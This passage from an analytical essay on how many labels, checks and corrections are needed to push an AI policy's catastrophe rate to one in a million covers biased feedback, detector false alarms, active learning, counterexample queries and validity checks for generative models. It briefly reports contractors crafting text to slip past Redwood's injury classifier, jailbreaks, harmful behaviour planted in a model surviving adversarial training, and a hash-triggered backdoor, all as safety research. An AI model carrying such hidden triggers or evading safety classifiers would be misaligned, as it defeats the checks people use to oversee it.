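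For a target of one in a million, the limit is almost exactly one corrupted example in a million. At that limit, a training set of ten million examples would contain about ten corrupted ones. To show by random checks that the corruption rate is below this limit, an inspector would have to examine about three million examples, as many as in the zero-failure test, and find none corrupted.

Learning is possible when η is below the limit, but it takes far more examples as η gets close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between η and the limit. With d = 1,000 and constants ignored, this is about 2 billion examples when η is half the limit and 110 billion when it is 99% of the limit.

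The adversary does so much damage because it can put all its errors where the learner has little other evidence. Diochnos shows that an adversary who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples makes learning no harder than random flips do.

An adversary who can change only labels, but can choose which ones, is dangerous again. It can pick a rare input with probability 2η and change half of its labels, so that the labels no longer show which answer is correct. The learner then risks an error rate of 2η, and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that no deterministic policy can guarantee a lower one. One wrong label in two million is therefore enough to prevent a deterministic policy from guaranteeing an error rate below one in a million. Blanc also proves that a learner can reduce the worst-case rate to just above η by returning a policy that makes some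 of its choices at random, because such a policy is wrong only half the time on the input the adversary picked.

### Systematic bias on a small fraction of inputs

Wrong labels can be concentrated on rare inputs even without an adversary, because reviewers often share the same misconception. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The paper assumes that feedback is biased on a fraction α of inputs, called the hard inputs.

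The argument compares two possible worlds. On hard inputs, action A is better in one world and action B in the other. When asked which they prefer on these inputs, people choose A with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other, where b is the strength of the bias. Their answers about all other inputs have the same probabilities in both worlds, so those answers don't help tell the worlds apart.

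An answer about a hard input provides little evidence. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions, the evidence is at most κ = 4b·artanh(2b), or roughly 8b² when b is small. Only a fraction α of random inputs are hard, so n answers provide at most nακ on average. By a standard inequality, any learner therefore picks the wrong world with probability at least ¼e^(−nακ). If a wrong choice incurs a loss of γ, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least (γ/4)e^(−nακ).

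Gaikwad concludes in the abstract that a learner needs exponentially many samples. The bound doesn't support this, because it shows the minimum loss shrinking exponentially as the number of samples, n, grows. For the bound to fall to 1% of γ, n has to reach ln(25)/(ακ), which grows only in proportion to 1/(αb²). If one input in a million is hard and b is 0.1, that is about 40 million answers. The number needed is linear in 1/α, as in the other bounds for rare inputs.

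To get around this, Gaikwad proposes a calibration oracle, a device that flags the hard inputs. With the same numbers, 230 answers about flagged inputs are enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. Finding 230 hard inputs still requires screening about 230 million random ones, so the total number of inputs is again of order 1/(αb²), but people have to judge only the flagged ones.

Both results assume that the learner knows which way people's answers lean in each world. If people reliably preferred the worse action on hard inputs, and the learner knew this, it could reverse their answers. Real bias is harder to correct because nobody knows its direction. Suppose reviewers approve a certain drug dose for patients with a rare kidney condition. Their labels would be the same whether the dose was safe or lethal, so the learner cannot tell which it is from any number of these labels, even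 if they come from more reviewers with the same training.

In that situation, a learner that fits the labels perfectly will have a catastrophe rate equal to the total probability of the inputs that reviewers wrongly approve. The bias is tolerable if this probability is below the target. Otherwise, the operator needs another source of evidence, such as a kidney specialist or records of what happened to patients. An oracle that flags these patients would help the operator choose which ones the specialist should review, but it couldn't replace the specialist's judgement.

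### False alarms when catastrophes are rare

Gaikwad also considers an oracle that makes mistakes. If it flags a fraction τ of the hard inputs and a fraction φ of the others, the share of flagged inputs that are actually hard is ατ/(ατ + (1 − α)φ). With α at one in a million, τ at 99% and φ at 1%, this share is about one in 10,000. People would then have to judge at least 2.3 million flagged inputs to get 230 answers about hard ones.

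Suppose a catastrophe detector raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs, and the policy's true catastrophe rate is one in a million. Among a million outputs there will be about 10,000 false alarms and one catastrophe, so nearly every output the detector flags will be harmless.

A tester could not learn the catastrophe rate by counting alarms without checking them. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, a catastrophe rate of one in a million raises the share of flagged outputs from 1% to about 1.0001%. To measure that difference, the tester would have to know the false-alarm rate to better than one part in 10,000. Even then, the random variation in the share of flagged outputs would be as large as the difference after ten billion outputs.

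People can instead review each flagged output. In a zero-failure test with three million outputs, the detector flags about 30,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them at a minute each takes 500 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for all three million.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn 1% of the harmless outputs they see, they condemn 300, and even a flawless policy fails the test. If reviewers' errors are independent, sending these 300 to a second reviewer leaves about three, and a third reviewer reduces the expected number to 0.03. The extra reviews add only about 300 judgements. But the errors may well be correlated, because an output that looks alarming to one person often looks alarming to the next. If the second and third reviewers each condemn a tenth of the harmless outputs that reach them, about three remain, and a flawless policy has a 95% chance of failing.

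Every stage can also miss a real catastrophe. If the detector and each of the three reviewers catch 90% of the catastrophes they see, again independently, only 66% get through all four stages. The test then has to cover 4.6 million outputs instead of 3 million to support the same conclusion. This increase is modest, but the tester has to know the 90% figure to calculate it. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 90% of catastrophes, the tester needs 29 known catastrophes, and the detector must catch all of them. If one output in a million is catastrophic, people would have to label about 29 million outputs without the detector's help to find 29 natural catastrophes. Invented catastrophes take much less work to collect, but they may be easier to recognise than the ones the policy really produces.

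The share of catastrophes a detector catches also depends on the policy. Suppose a policy starts with a catastrophe rate of one in a thousand, and the detector catches 99% of these catastrophes. If developers train the policy until the detector catches nothing, the catastrophes it misses can remain at a rate of one in 100,000. That is ten times a target of one in a million, but the policy would pass any test scored by the detector, however large. To rule this out by random checks, people would have to review about three million of the outputs that the detector did not flag, which is as much work as testing the policy without a detector.

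## Choosing which examples to label

Nearly all the random labels counted so far go to ordinary inputs whose right answer was never in doubt. Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and a log file may hold millions of them, so an active learner can select only those whose labels it needs. The number of labels this saves depends mostly on whether the learner starts with a rough idea of which inputs are likely to lead to catastrophic outputs.

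### Twenty labels for a cut-off, a million for a hidden band

The valve controller from the first section has to find the pressure above which opening the valve is catastrophic. With random examples, this took about 3.7 million labels for a target of one in a million. Suppose the learner instead collects 3.7 million unlabelled pressures, sorts them and requests a label for the middle one. If opening the valve is harmless there, it is harmless at every lower pressure too, so one label is enough to classify half the collection. Repeating this on the remaining half classifies every pressure with 22 labels in total, which gives the learner the same labelled data as before.

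If the learner is given D and can construct any pressure, it doesn't need the collection. Each label halves the probability, under D, of the range that may contain the cut-off, so log₂(1/ε) labels reduce that probability to ε. Reaching one in a million takes 20 labels, and a target a thousand times stricter takes ten more.

The pump that shakes its pipes apart within a band of speeds is much harder. If its speeds are divided into a million stretches of equal probability, the dangerous band might fill just one of them. A label from any other stretch is harmless and rules out only that stretch. If the band is equally likely to be anywhere, the learner has to try 950,000 stretches for a 95% chance of finding it. It would need about 3 million random examples for the same chance, so choosing examples reduces the number of labels only by a factor of about three, as it did for an isolated leaf in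 a decision tree.

Once one labelled example falls inside the band, at most 42 more locate both ends. Most of the labels go to finding the first catastrophe, and a wider band takes fewer to find. If engineers know that any dangerous band has a probability of at least 1%, about 100 evenly spaced labels are sure to hit it, and about 30 more locate its ends.

### The disagreement coefficient

A rule by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner works for any hypothesis class in the realizable case. The learner goes through unlabelled inputs one at a time and asks for a label only if two functions in the class that fit all the earlier labels disagree about the new input. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, calls this roughly the least we could expect of an active learner.

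The disagreement coefficient θ, which also appears in the bound for decision trees, predicts how often the rule must request a label. Candidate functions that differ from the correct one with probability at most r may disagree with each other on some inputs. θ is the largest possible ratio, as r varies, of those inputs' total probability to r.

The number of labels needed grows with θ. Suppose the functions the learner hasn't ruled out all have error rates of at most r. The disputed inputs then have a total probability of at most θr. To halve r, the learner has to reduce the error rate *among disputed inputs* to about 1/(2θ), which takes on the order of θd labels. Going from r = 1 to r = ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is on the order of θ·d·log₂(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller factors. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) likewise finds that the number of labels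 is logarithmic in the realizable case when θ is bounded.

Hanneke calculates θ for evenly distributed inputs. Cut-offs that differ from the right one on at most a fraction r of the inputs lie within r of it on either side, so the disputed stretch has probability 2r and θ = 2. For a band of width w, each end can move by r in either direction, so the disputed inputs have probability 4r. But once r is larger than w, the candidates also include functions that put a short band somewhere else entirely, so every input is disputed. This gives θ = max(1/w, 4).

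The table uses the formula with ε set to one in a million and leaves out constants. Its last row is for rules that compare a weighted sum of 1,000 measurements with zero, on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Hanneke gives a θ of at most π√1000, or about 99, for these rules.

| What the learner has to find | d | θ | Chosen labels, θ·d·log₂(1/ε) | Random labels, d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1 | 2 | 40 | 1 million |
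| Band with probability 1% | 2 | 100 | 4,000 | 2 million |
| Band with probability 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 million | 40 million (no saving) | 2 million |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 measurements | 1,000 | 99 | 2 million | 1 billion |

In the last row, choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 500, but half of all inputs in that row are dangerous. A few random labels would have revealed the danger, and the learner is only refining its boundary. For bands, θ grows as the danger gets rarer, so active learning helps least when the policy is already almost safe.

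*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) gives a simpler test that doesn't depend on D. The star number s of a class is the largest number of inputs for which some function in the class can be changed on any one of them, without changing its answers on the others, and still be in the class. Cut-offs have s = 2. Bands have infinite s, because a policy that treats every speed as harmless could be wrong about any single speed. Boxes also have infinite s, as do weighted-sum rules with two or more measurements. Hanneke and Yang prove that if s is finite, a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, but if s is infinite, the worst case over D requires at least on the order of 1/ε labels. Guaranteeing an exponential saving for a class with infinite s therefore requires an assumption about D or about which exceptions are possible.

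Choosing examples also saves less when no policy in the class is perfect. If the best policy has an error rate of L\*, Hanneke and Yang show that getting within ε of that rate takes at least on the order of d(L\*/ε)² labels, even when the examples are chosen. With d = 1,000, L\* = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001, that is a billion labels, compared with a trillion for random examples. The number of labels needed for chosen examples still grows with the square of 1/ε.

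### Learning from counterexamples

Suppose the learner has a helper who can always find an input on which a given policy is catastrophic, if one exists. The learner proposes a policy, revises it using the helper's counterexample, and repeats this until the helper finds no more. Angluin introduced this model in 1988. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) compares it to how developers release a language model, collect complaints and update it.

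The number of counterexamples has a limit that does not depend on ε at all. Assume, as for the plant controller, that each input has one safe action and one catastrophic one, and that some policy in the class is always safe. The limit is the class's Littlestone dimension, the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of the following kind. Each node holds an input, its two branches stand for the two possible answers, and for every path down the tree some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The argument has four steps:

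- The learner keeps a list of all functions that fit the counterexamples so far. Call the Littlestone dimension of this list k.
- Any input x divides the list into functions that answer yes and functions that answer no. The two groups can't both have dimension k, because we could then hang their two trees below x and get a tree of depth k + 1. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) uses the same step.
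- On each x, the learner's policy gives the answer of whichever group has the larger dimension. If that answer is wrong, the right function is in the other group, which has a dimension of at most k − 1.
- Each counterexample therefore lowers k by at least one. When k reaches zero, all the remaining functions agree on every input, and one of them is right.

The final policy has a catastrophe rate of zero on every input distribution, including one that a hostile user picks. The bound is tight for deterministic learners, because the helper can walk down the deepest tree and contradict the learner at every node.

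A complete tree of depth k needs 2^k different functions, so a class of M functions has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ M. For the server trees with 1,041 leaves, this gives at most about 10,000 corrections, compared with 7 billion random labels. If at most one input is dangerous, the dimension is 1. The learner proposes treating every input as harmless, and the first counterexample identifies the dangerous one. If the learner instead chose which inputs to have labelled, finding that input could take a million labels.

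Cut-offs on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension, because the helper can always find a pressure between the proposed cut-off and the right one. If the gauge has only a million possible readings, the dimension is 19.

The learner's policy need not belong to the hypothesis class, and requiring it to can increase the number of proposals needed. Braverman and colleagues consider a class in which exactly one of n inputs is positive. A learner that has to name one each time can need n − 1 proposals if the helper always replies that the named input was wrong. But if the helper picks at random between the two inputs that the proposal gets wrong, half of the replies reveal the answer, and about two are enough on average. They also prove that for any finite class, the expected number stays of the order of the Littlestone dimension if the helper would choose each input with the same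 probability when the proposal and the right function were swapped. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) describes an infinite class of Littlestone dimension 1 for which no limit on the expected number holds for every target.

With more than two actions, learning that an action was catastrophic doesn't reveal which one would have been safe. Braverman and colleagues show that having k possible actions can multiply the number of corrections by a factor of order k log k, or about 23 for ten actions.

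### The cost of the search

Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes includes a procedure of this kind, which he calls hardening. Before each episode, the procedure runs the learner in every possible environment. If any run is catastrophic, it adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. Christiano notes that it adds at most as many transcripts as the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. He says the difficulty is that the search is exponential.

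The oracle has to label every harmless transcript that the search turns up, in addition to providing the corrections. A server with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. An automated judge that handled a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to get through them all.

The learner could instead look for catastrophes by labelling random examples, and stop when a policy goes long enough without one. But if each rejected policy has a catastrophe rate of about one in a million, finding its first catastrophe takes a million labels on average, and 10,000 corrections take 10 billion labels. This is no better than the 7 billion that were enough for fitting random examples. A small mistake bound therefore saves labels only if some method finds counterexamples much faster than random sampling does.

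In adversarial training, a second learner searches for the examples. In Christiano's version, this adversary plays the role of the environment and is rewarded for each catastrophe it provokes. After the adversary has failed many times in a row, the agent starts a real episode, in the hope that the real world is no more likely to provoke a catastrophe than the adversary was. Christiano doubted that this would work on its own.

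*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a related problem in which an attacker may alter each input within certain limits. With a perfect attacker to learn from, a class is learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. But perfect attacks are generally intractable, even for simple kinds of alteration. With an imperfect attacker, the paper's guarantee covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and only if it doesn't adapt, so a different attacker might succeed far more often.

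### Why mistake bounds are hard to compute

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that an operator cannot know in advance how many corrections a language model still needs. They treat writing a reply as a series of yes-or-no predictions about which tokens belong in it. The best possible bound on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe replies.

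Their argument rests on a theorem from *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017). If the randomized exponential time hypothesis is true, approximating the Littlestone dimension to within some fixed percentage takes more than polynomial time, even given a table of every function's answer on every input. The hypothesis is that certain logic puzzles have no algorithm much faster than exponential search. Manurangsi (2022) proved stronger results of the same kind in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*.

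Spelda and Stritecky conclude that neither defenders nor attackers can predict how many mistakes a model will make, and that this may favour defenders. The theorem supports less than that. It shows that no fast method works for *all* classes, including artificial ones built to be hard, but rough upper bounds such as log₂ M still hold. An attacker also doesn't need to know the worst-case number of mistakes to cause one. In Spelda and Stritecky's demonstration, which uses only a handful of prompts, a false hint in the question was enough to produce a wrong answer.

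The theorem limits what an operator can infer from a record of corrections. After 500 corrections, the operator may have no practical way to calculate whether the next one will be the last.

### Sampling from a guess at where catastrophes lie

People often have some idea of what might go wrong. The forum post *Online Learning 2* develops a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor for using such guesses. A learner must commit to one of K policies after an exploration phase. Catastrophes during that phase do no harm, because they are simulated or because people only evaluate the proposed actions.

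Each policy earns a reward of at most b on an input, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is a tiny number called the risk tolerance. The learner should, with probability at least 1 − δ, choose a policy whose average payoff is within g of the best. With a standard algorithm that draws inputs from D, the number of steps is of order

K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ) / g².

The square arises because payoffs range from −1/τ to b, and the number of samples needed to estimate an average grows with the square of the range.

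Taylor's idea is to draw some inputs from a guess at where each policy's catastrophes lie. The guess must contain a "grain of truth": if an input accounts for some share of a policy's catastrophes, the guess must give it at least 1/a of that share. A perfect guess has a = 1. The learner reweights each catastrophe to correct for the guess having made it more common, and caps the resulting penalty at a(g + b). The number of steps is then of order

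K · (b + a(g + b))² · ln(1/δ) / g².

The cap does no damage because it affects only policies that are already bad. It is set so that any policy risky enough to reach it still has an average penalty of at least g + b. Rewards are at most b, so such a policy's payoff is at most −g. The post assumes that some policy carries no risk, and that policy's payoff is at least zero.

For example, if b = 1, g = 0.1, τ = 10⁻⁶, δ = 5% and a = 100, the chosen policy has a catastrophe rate of at most about 1.1 in a million. Ignoring constants, the standard algorithm needs 3 × 10¹⁴ steps per policy and the guided one needs 3.7 million, which is 81 million times fewer.

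The post gives a different formula for the improvement, a(g + b)/(b + 1/τ), which is about 0.0001 for these values. This fraction is upside down and is missing a b and the square. Inverting it gives only about 9,000, so the post would still understate the improvement its own formulas imply.

But the standard algorithm is a weak baseline. A zero-failure test would check each policy with 3 million random labels, slightly fewer than the guided algorithm takes. In a comment on the post, Christiano similarly compared the result to checking a policy by trying it repeatedly, and suggested that the number of steps should grow in proportion to a, not a². One of the post's authors agreed that the square was almost certainly unnecessary, and added that the method's distinctive feature was that it could trade a small risk against reward instead of requiring zero risk.

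The linear version is easy to derive. If a policy has any catastrophes, at least 1/a of the inputs drawn from its guess are catastrophic. Such a policy has at most a δ chance of giving a·ln(1/δ) harmless results in a row, so that many are enough to accept a policy as free of catastrophes. When a = 100 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 300 labels.

If the guess is D itself, a = 1/ε for a policy that just misses the target, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure test. A better guess lowers a. In the server example, a policy with a catastrophe rate of one in a million destroys data in about 134 of the dangerous region's 1,024 cells. Drawing inputs evenly from that region gives a ≈ 7.6, so the test needs 23 labels instead of 3 million.

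All of this depends on the guess. If it leaves out one kind of catastrophe, a is infinite for any policy that fails in that way, and 300 harmless results can't show whether the policy is safe or the guess is wrong. According to the post, it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every policy. In a sequel, *Online Learning 3*, an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner decides when to explore. Regret and the number of exploration steps can then both grow more slowly than the total number of steps, but the learner's estimates of how often to check for catastrophes must never be too low, and their total must not be much too high.

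### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a task that stood in for avoiding catastrophes (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers took a language model that continued fan fiction and defined a catastrophe as any continuation that injured a character. A second, smaller model scored each continuation and blocked those it classified as injurious, so a catastrophe got through only if this classifier missed it.

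The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each a three-sentence prompt with a one-sentence continuation. The researchers then collected failures in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets meant to get past the classifier. GPT-3 produced 12,514 more by paraphrasing the ones that succeeded. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

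Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the one trained on all three sets. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26.

Random testing showed no such improvement. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The miss rate was this low because the threshold was very strict, and the classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Raters still liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Two or three misses are far too few to reveal a modest improvement. Confirming that training had halved the miss rate would have taken on the order of a million labelled snippets.

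In the experiment, a directed search could find failures much faster than random sampling. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each snippet would need over 400 hours on average to find one failure by random sampling, while a contractor could write one in 20 minutes. But the written failures were not representative of those that occur naturally, so removing them would not necessarily lower the natural rate.

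Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the same tool had needed about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

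Redwood Research suggested several causes in its retrospective. The small classifier never fit the adversarial examples it was trained on, so the experiment lacked even the practical equivalent of the realizable case. Contractors mostly wrote examples with borderline injuries and reused simple tricks, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. That would fit the theory of Montasser and colleagues, in which training against one imperfect attacker protects only against that attacker.

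### How much a search covers

Later work gives little reason to think that larger models or simple defences close this gap. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) notes that general-purpose systems were still vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and that attacks had beaten even superhuman AI systems. Spelda and Stritecky cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which harmful behaviour planted in a model survived adversarial training.

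These results show that searches miss failures, but not what fraction they miss. An operator needs that fraction to turn a fruitless search into a limit on the catastrophe rate. Suppose a search would, at least half the time, expose a policy that misses the target. Five independent searches would then have at most about a 3% chance of passing such a policy. If a search would expose it only one time in a thousand, five fruitless searches give almost no evidence that the policy meets the target.

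Testers could estimate the figure by planting failures and counting how many the searchers find, much as they would use known catastrophes to check a detector. But natural failures may be much harder to find than planted ones. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan quotes the Redwood paper's example of a model that misbehaves whenever a hash (a scrambled code computed from its input) begins with 80 zeros. Finding such an input by trial and error would take about 10²⁴ attempts, although someone who could read the model's weights might notice the rule directly.

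## Counting validity checks for a model that generates outputs

In most of the examples so far, each input has one safe action and one catastrophic one. A model that writes text or code has a vast number of acceptable outputs, and its developers want it to produce them about as often as skilled people do. Suppose a company wants a model that writes maintenance commands for its servers. It has logs of commands that its engineers ran safely, and a reviewer can judge whether any other command would destroy data. A validity query is a request for the reviewer to label an output that the learner has generated or made up.

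Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, formalized this problem. The examples are random draws from a distribution P that contains only valid outputs. The learner has a class Q of candidate models, each of which is itself a distribution over outputs. A loss between 0 and M measures how badly a model fits P, and it is high when the model gives little probability to outputs that are common in P. The learned model has to meet two tolerances:

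- Its loss may exceed that of the best fully valid model in Q by at most ε₁.
- It may produce an invalid output with probability at most ε₂.

If "invalid" means catastrophic, ε₂ is the target rate. Validity alone is trivial to achieve, because a model that only repeats commands from the logs never produces an invalid one. Checking a finished model still requires only a zero-failure test on its own outputs.

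### Why valid examples do not reveal invalid outputs

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that a learner choosing between just two models can fail however many valid examples it sees. In their construction, outputs are numbers between 0 and 1. One model draws evenly from the lower half and the other from the upper half. In one world, every number in the lower half is valid, along with a huge but finite set of numbers scattered over the upper half. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half of the examples come from the lower half and half from the upper half.

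A million examples drawn from a few trillion scattered numbers are unlikely to include a repeat. Without repeats, the examples look the same in both worlds, so in at least one world the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time. Nearly all of that model's outputs are invalid. A single validity query on a random output from either model would have shown which model was right.

Something similar happens when developers fit a language model to text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns any such model into a classifier that accepts an output if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper tests the classifier on an equal mix of valid text and random errors, and shows that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in error-free training text appear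 only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound is less useful for rare catastrophes, because it subtracts the ratio of valid to invalid outputs and a term for poor calibration. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, the ratio is about 0.3%, nearly 3,000 times a target rate of one in a million.

### Learners that must return a model from the class

A proper learner has to return a member of Q, and ensuring that its output is valid can take a very large number of queries. In the simplest example from Hanneke and colleagues, every model in Q outputs 0 half the time and some other number, unique to that model, the rest of the time. The examples are always 0, and only one other number is valid. A proper learner has to query numbers one after another to find it. A model that always outputs 0 would be valid and fit the examples perfectly, but it isn't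 in Q.

Their general lower bound hides a set instead of a number. An output is now a row of d switches:

- Each example has exactly one switch on, and all d switches are equally likely.
- A hidden set contains d/3 of the switches. An output is valid if fewer than d/6 switches are on, or if every switch that is on belongs to the hidden set.
- Each model in Q has its own set of switches. It turns each of these on or off at random and leaves the others off. Its loss is the share of examples that it can't produce.

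The model that uses the hidden set produces only valid outputs and has a loss of 2/3. Any model within 1/(2d) of that loss must use at least d/3 switches, and if any of them lies outside the hidden set, more than a quarter of the model's outputs are invalid. The learner therefore has to find the hidden set exactly.

The examples give no information about the hidden set, because an output with one switch on is valid whatever the set is. Queries with fewer than d/6 switches on are always valid, and those with more than d/3 are always invalid. Hanneke and colleagues construct e^(d/216) possible hidden sets that overlap so little that each query between these limits can rule out at most one of them.

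Since ε₁ is 1/(2d) in this construction, the learner needs 2^Ω(1/ε₁) queries, where Ω(·) omits a constant factor. This holds even when ε₂ is as lenient as 1/4. The constant is small, so the proof guarantees only that the learner needs about five queries for ε₁ = 0.1%, but more than five billion for ε₁ = 0.01%. Here too, a model outside Q would avoid the problem, because turning on one switch at random is always valid and covers every example.

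### Filtering one model through later ones

If the learner may return any model, Hanneke and colleagues need only on the order of M² ln|Q|/(ε₁²ε₂) queries, where |Q| is the number of models in the class. Their algorithm works as follows:

- Among the models that can't produce any output already known to be invalid, choose the one that fits the examples best.
- Generate a large batch of outputs from this model and query them all. If every one is valid, return the model.
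- Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list of known ones and choose again, for up to R rounds, where R is about 32M/ε₁.
- If no model has passed by then, pick one of the rounds at random and return its model with a filter. The filter lets an output through only if the model from some later round could also produce it. It replaces everything else with a fixed output known to be valid.

The filter works because models chosen in different rounds can share very few invalid outputs. Suppose the current model has a probability of at least ε₂/R of producing invalid outputs that some other model in Q could also produce. Each batch is large enough that at least one of those outputs will very probably appear in it, and the learner then never chooses that other model. So the current model has a probability of less than ε₂/R of producing invalid outputs that any given later model could also produce.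 Since there are fewer than R later models, the total probability of invalid outputs getting through the filter is less than ε₂.

The filter also worsens the fit only slightly. It blocks a valid output only if the learner happens to pick the last round whose model can produce that output. Each output has at most one such round, so on average the filter blocks at most 1/R of what P produces, which adds at most M/R to the loss.

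If ε₂ is one in a million, ε₁ is 0.1, M is 1 and ln|Q| is 1,000, the formula gives 100 billion queries, and the constants in the proof raise the worst case to about 100 trillion. Both figures far exceed the 3 million queries needed to check a finished model, but the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with 1/ε₁.

The algorithm depends on models that give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary language model gives every string some tiny probability, so the filter would block nothing unless sampling excluded unlikely words. The algorithm also needs at least one fully valid model in Q. If even the best model produces invalid outputs at some rate α, and the learner must stay within ε₂ of that rate, the bound from Hanneke and colleagues rises to order M³ ln²|Q|/(ε₁³ε₂³). For the same numbers, that is about 10²⁷ queries.

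### When validity costs less

In the switches example, the models in Q put much of their probability on outputs that never occur in P. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) show in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* that ensuring validity can take far fewer queries when there is no such mismatch. If Q contains P, the learner can choose the model that makes the examples most probable, without any validity queries.

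A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model q produces invalid outputs at a rate above ε₂. It then puts less than 1 − ε₂ of its probability on valid outputs, while P puts all of its probability on them. For an example drawn from P, the ratio of q's probability to P's therefore averages less than 1 − ε₂. Over n independent examples, the product of these ratios averages less than (1 − ε₂)^n, so the chance that q fits the examples at least as well as P does is below e^(−ε₂n). So ln(|Q|/δ)/ε₂ examples are enough, as with a finite class of policies. That is about a billion in the running example. Rittler and Chaudhuri's theorem has the same order and adds a requirement of order 1/ε₁² for the fit. They also prove that some proper learning problems need more than 1/(8ε₂) examples, which is 125,000 here.

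All of those examples must be valid. If one command in 100,000 in the engineers' logs destroyed data, a model that fits the logs well would produce such commands at about the same rate, which is ten times the target. Screening the logs first would take about a billion labels. The company also can't easily confirm that Q contains P, because P is unknown.

Rittler and Chaudhuri also consider a mismatched Q when the set of valid outputs belongs to a known class of VC dimension D. Their learner first fits a model without regard to validity. It then queries a batch of the model's outputs, trains a classifier on the answers and blocks whatever the classifier rejects. This amounts to PAC learning of a catastrophe detector, with the model's own outputs as the input distribution, so the number of queries is again of order D/ε₂, up to a logarithm. (Active learning could reduce it further in favourable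 cases.)

More validity checks are needed if the fitted model often generates invalid outputs. If only a fraction γ of its outputs are valid, blocking the invalid ones makes the remaining outputs up to 1/γ times as common, including any invalid ones that the classifier misses. The classifier therefore has to be more accurate, which raises the number of checks to D/(γε₂).

Under a similar assumption about the valid set, Wu and colleagues' learner needs no queries, even without a good class of models. It keeps every candidate set that contains all the examples, then returns the most informative distribution that stays almost entirely inside each of those sets. "Informative" can mean, for instance, that the distribution often produces outputs that weren't among the examples. On the order of D ln(1/ε₂)/ε₂ examples are enough to make the result valid and at least as informative as P. But an informative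 model need not resemble P, so it might write safe commands that nobody wants. The method is also computationally inefficient.

The table uses the same numbers as before, with D = 1,000 and γ close to 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What the learner may return | What it assumes | Valid examples | Validity queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from Q | Q contains a valid model | Any number | Exponential in 1/ε₁ |
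| A filtered model | Q contains a valid model | 100,000 | 100 billion |
| A filtered model | Q contains a valid model, and the valid set has a known form | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| A model from Q | Q contains P | 1 billion | 0 |
| Any distribution, with no guarantee of fit | The valid set has a known form | 1 billion | 0 |

Tightening ε₁ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the 100 billion queries to 10 trillion but leaves the 1 billion unchanged. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of valid sets, a learner that makes no queries needs at least 3D/(128ε₂) examples when δ is at most ε₂, or about 23 million in the running example. This bound applies only to learners that must produce new outputs as often as P does.

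A few queries can sometimes replace many examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) counts the distinct valid strings a learner has to see before everything it produces is valid, even if an adversary chooses their order. For three candidate languages over a two-letter alphabet, each described by an 11-state machine that never returns to a state it has left, the paper's upper bound is 2³¹ strings, about 2 billion. One query lowers that bound to 2²¹, about 2 million.

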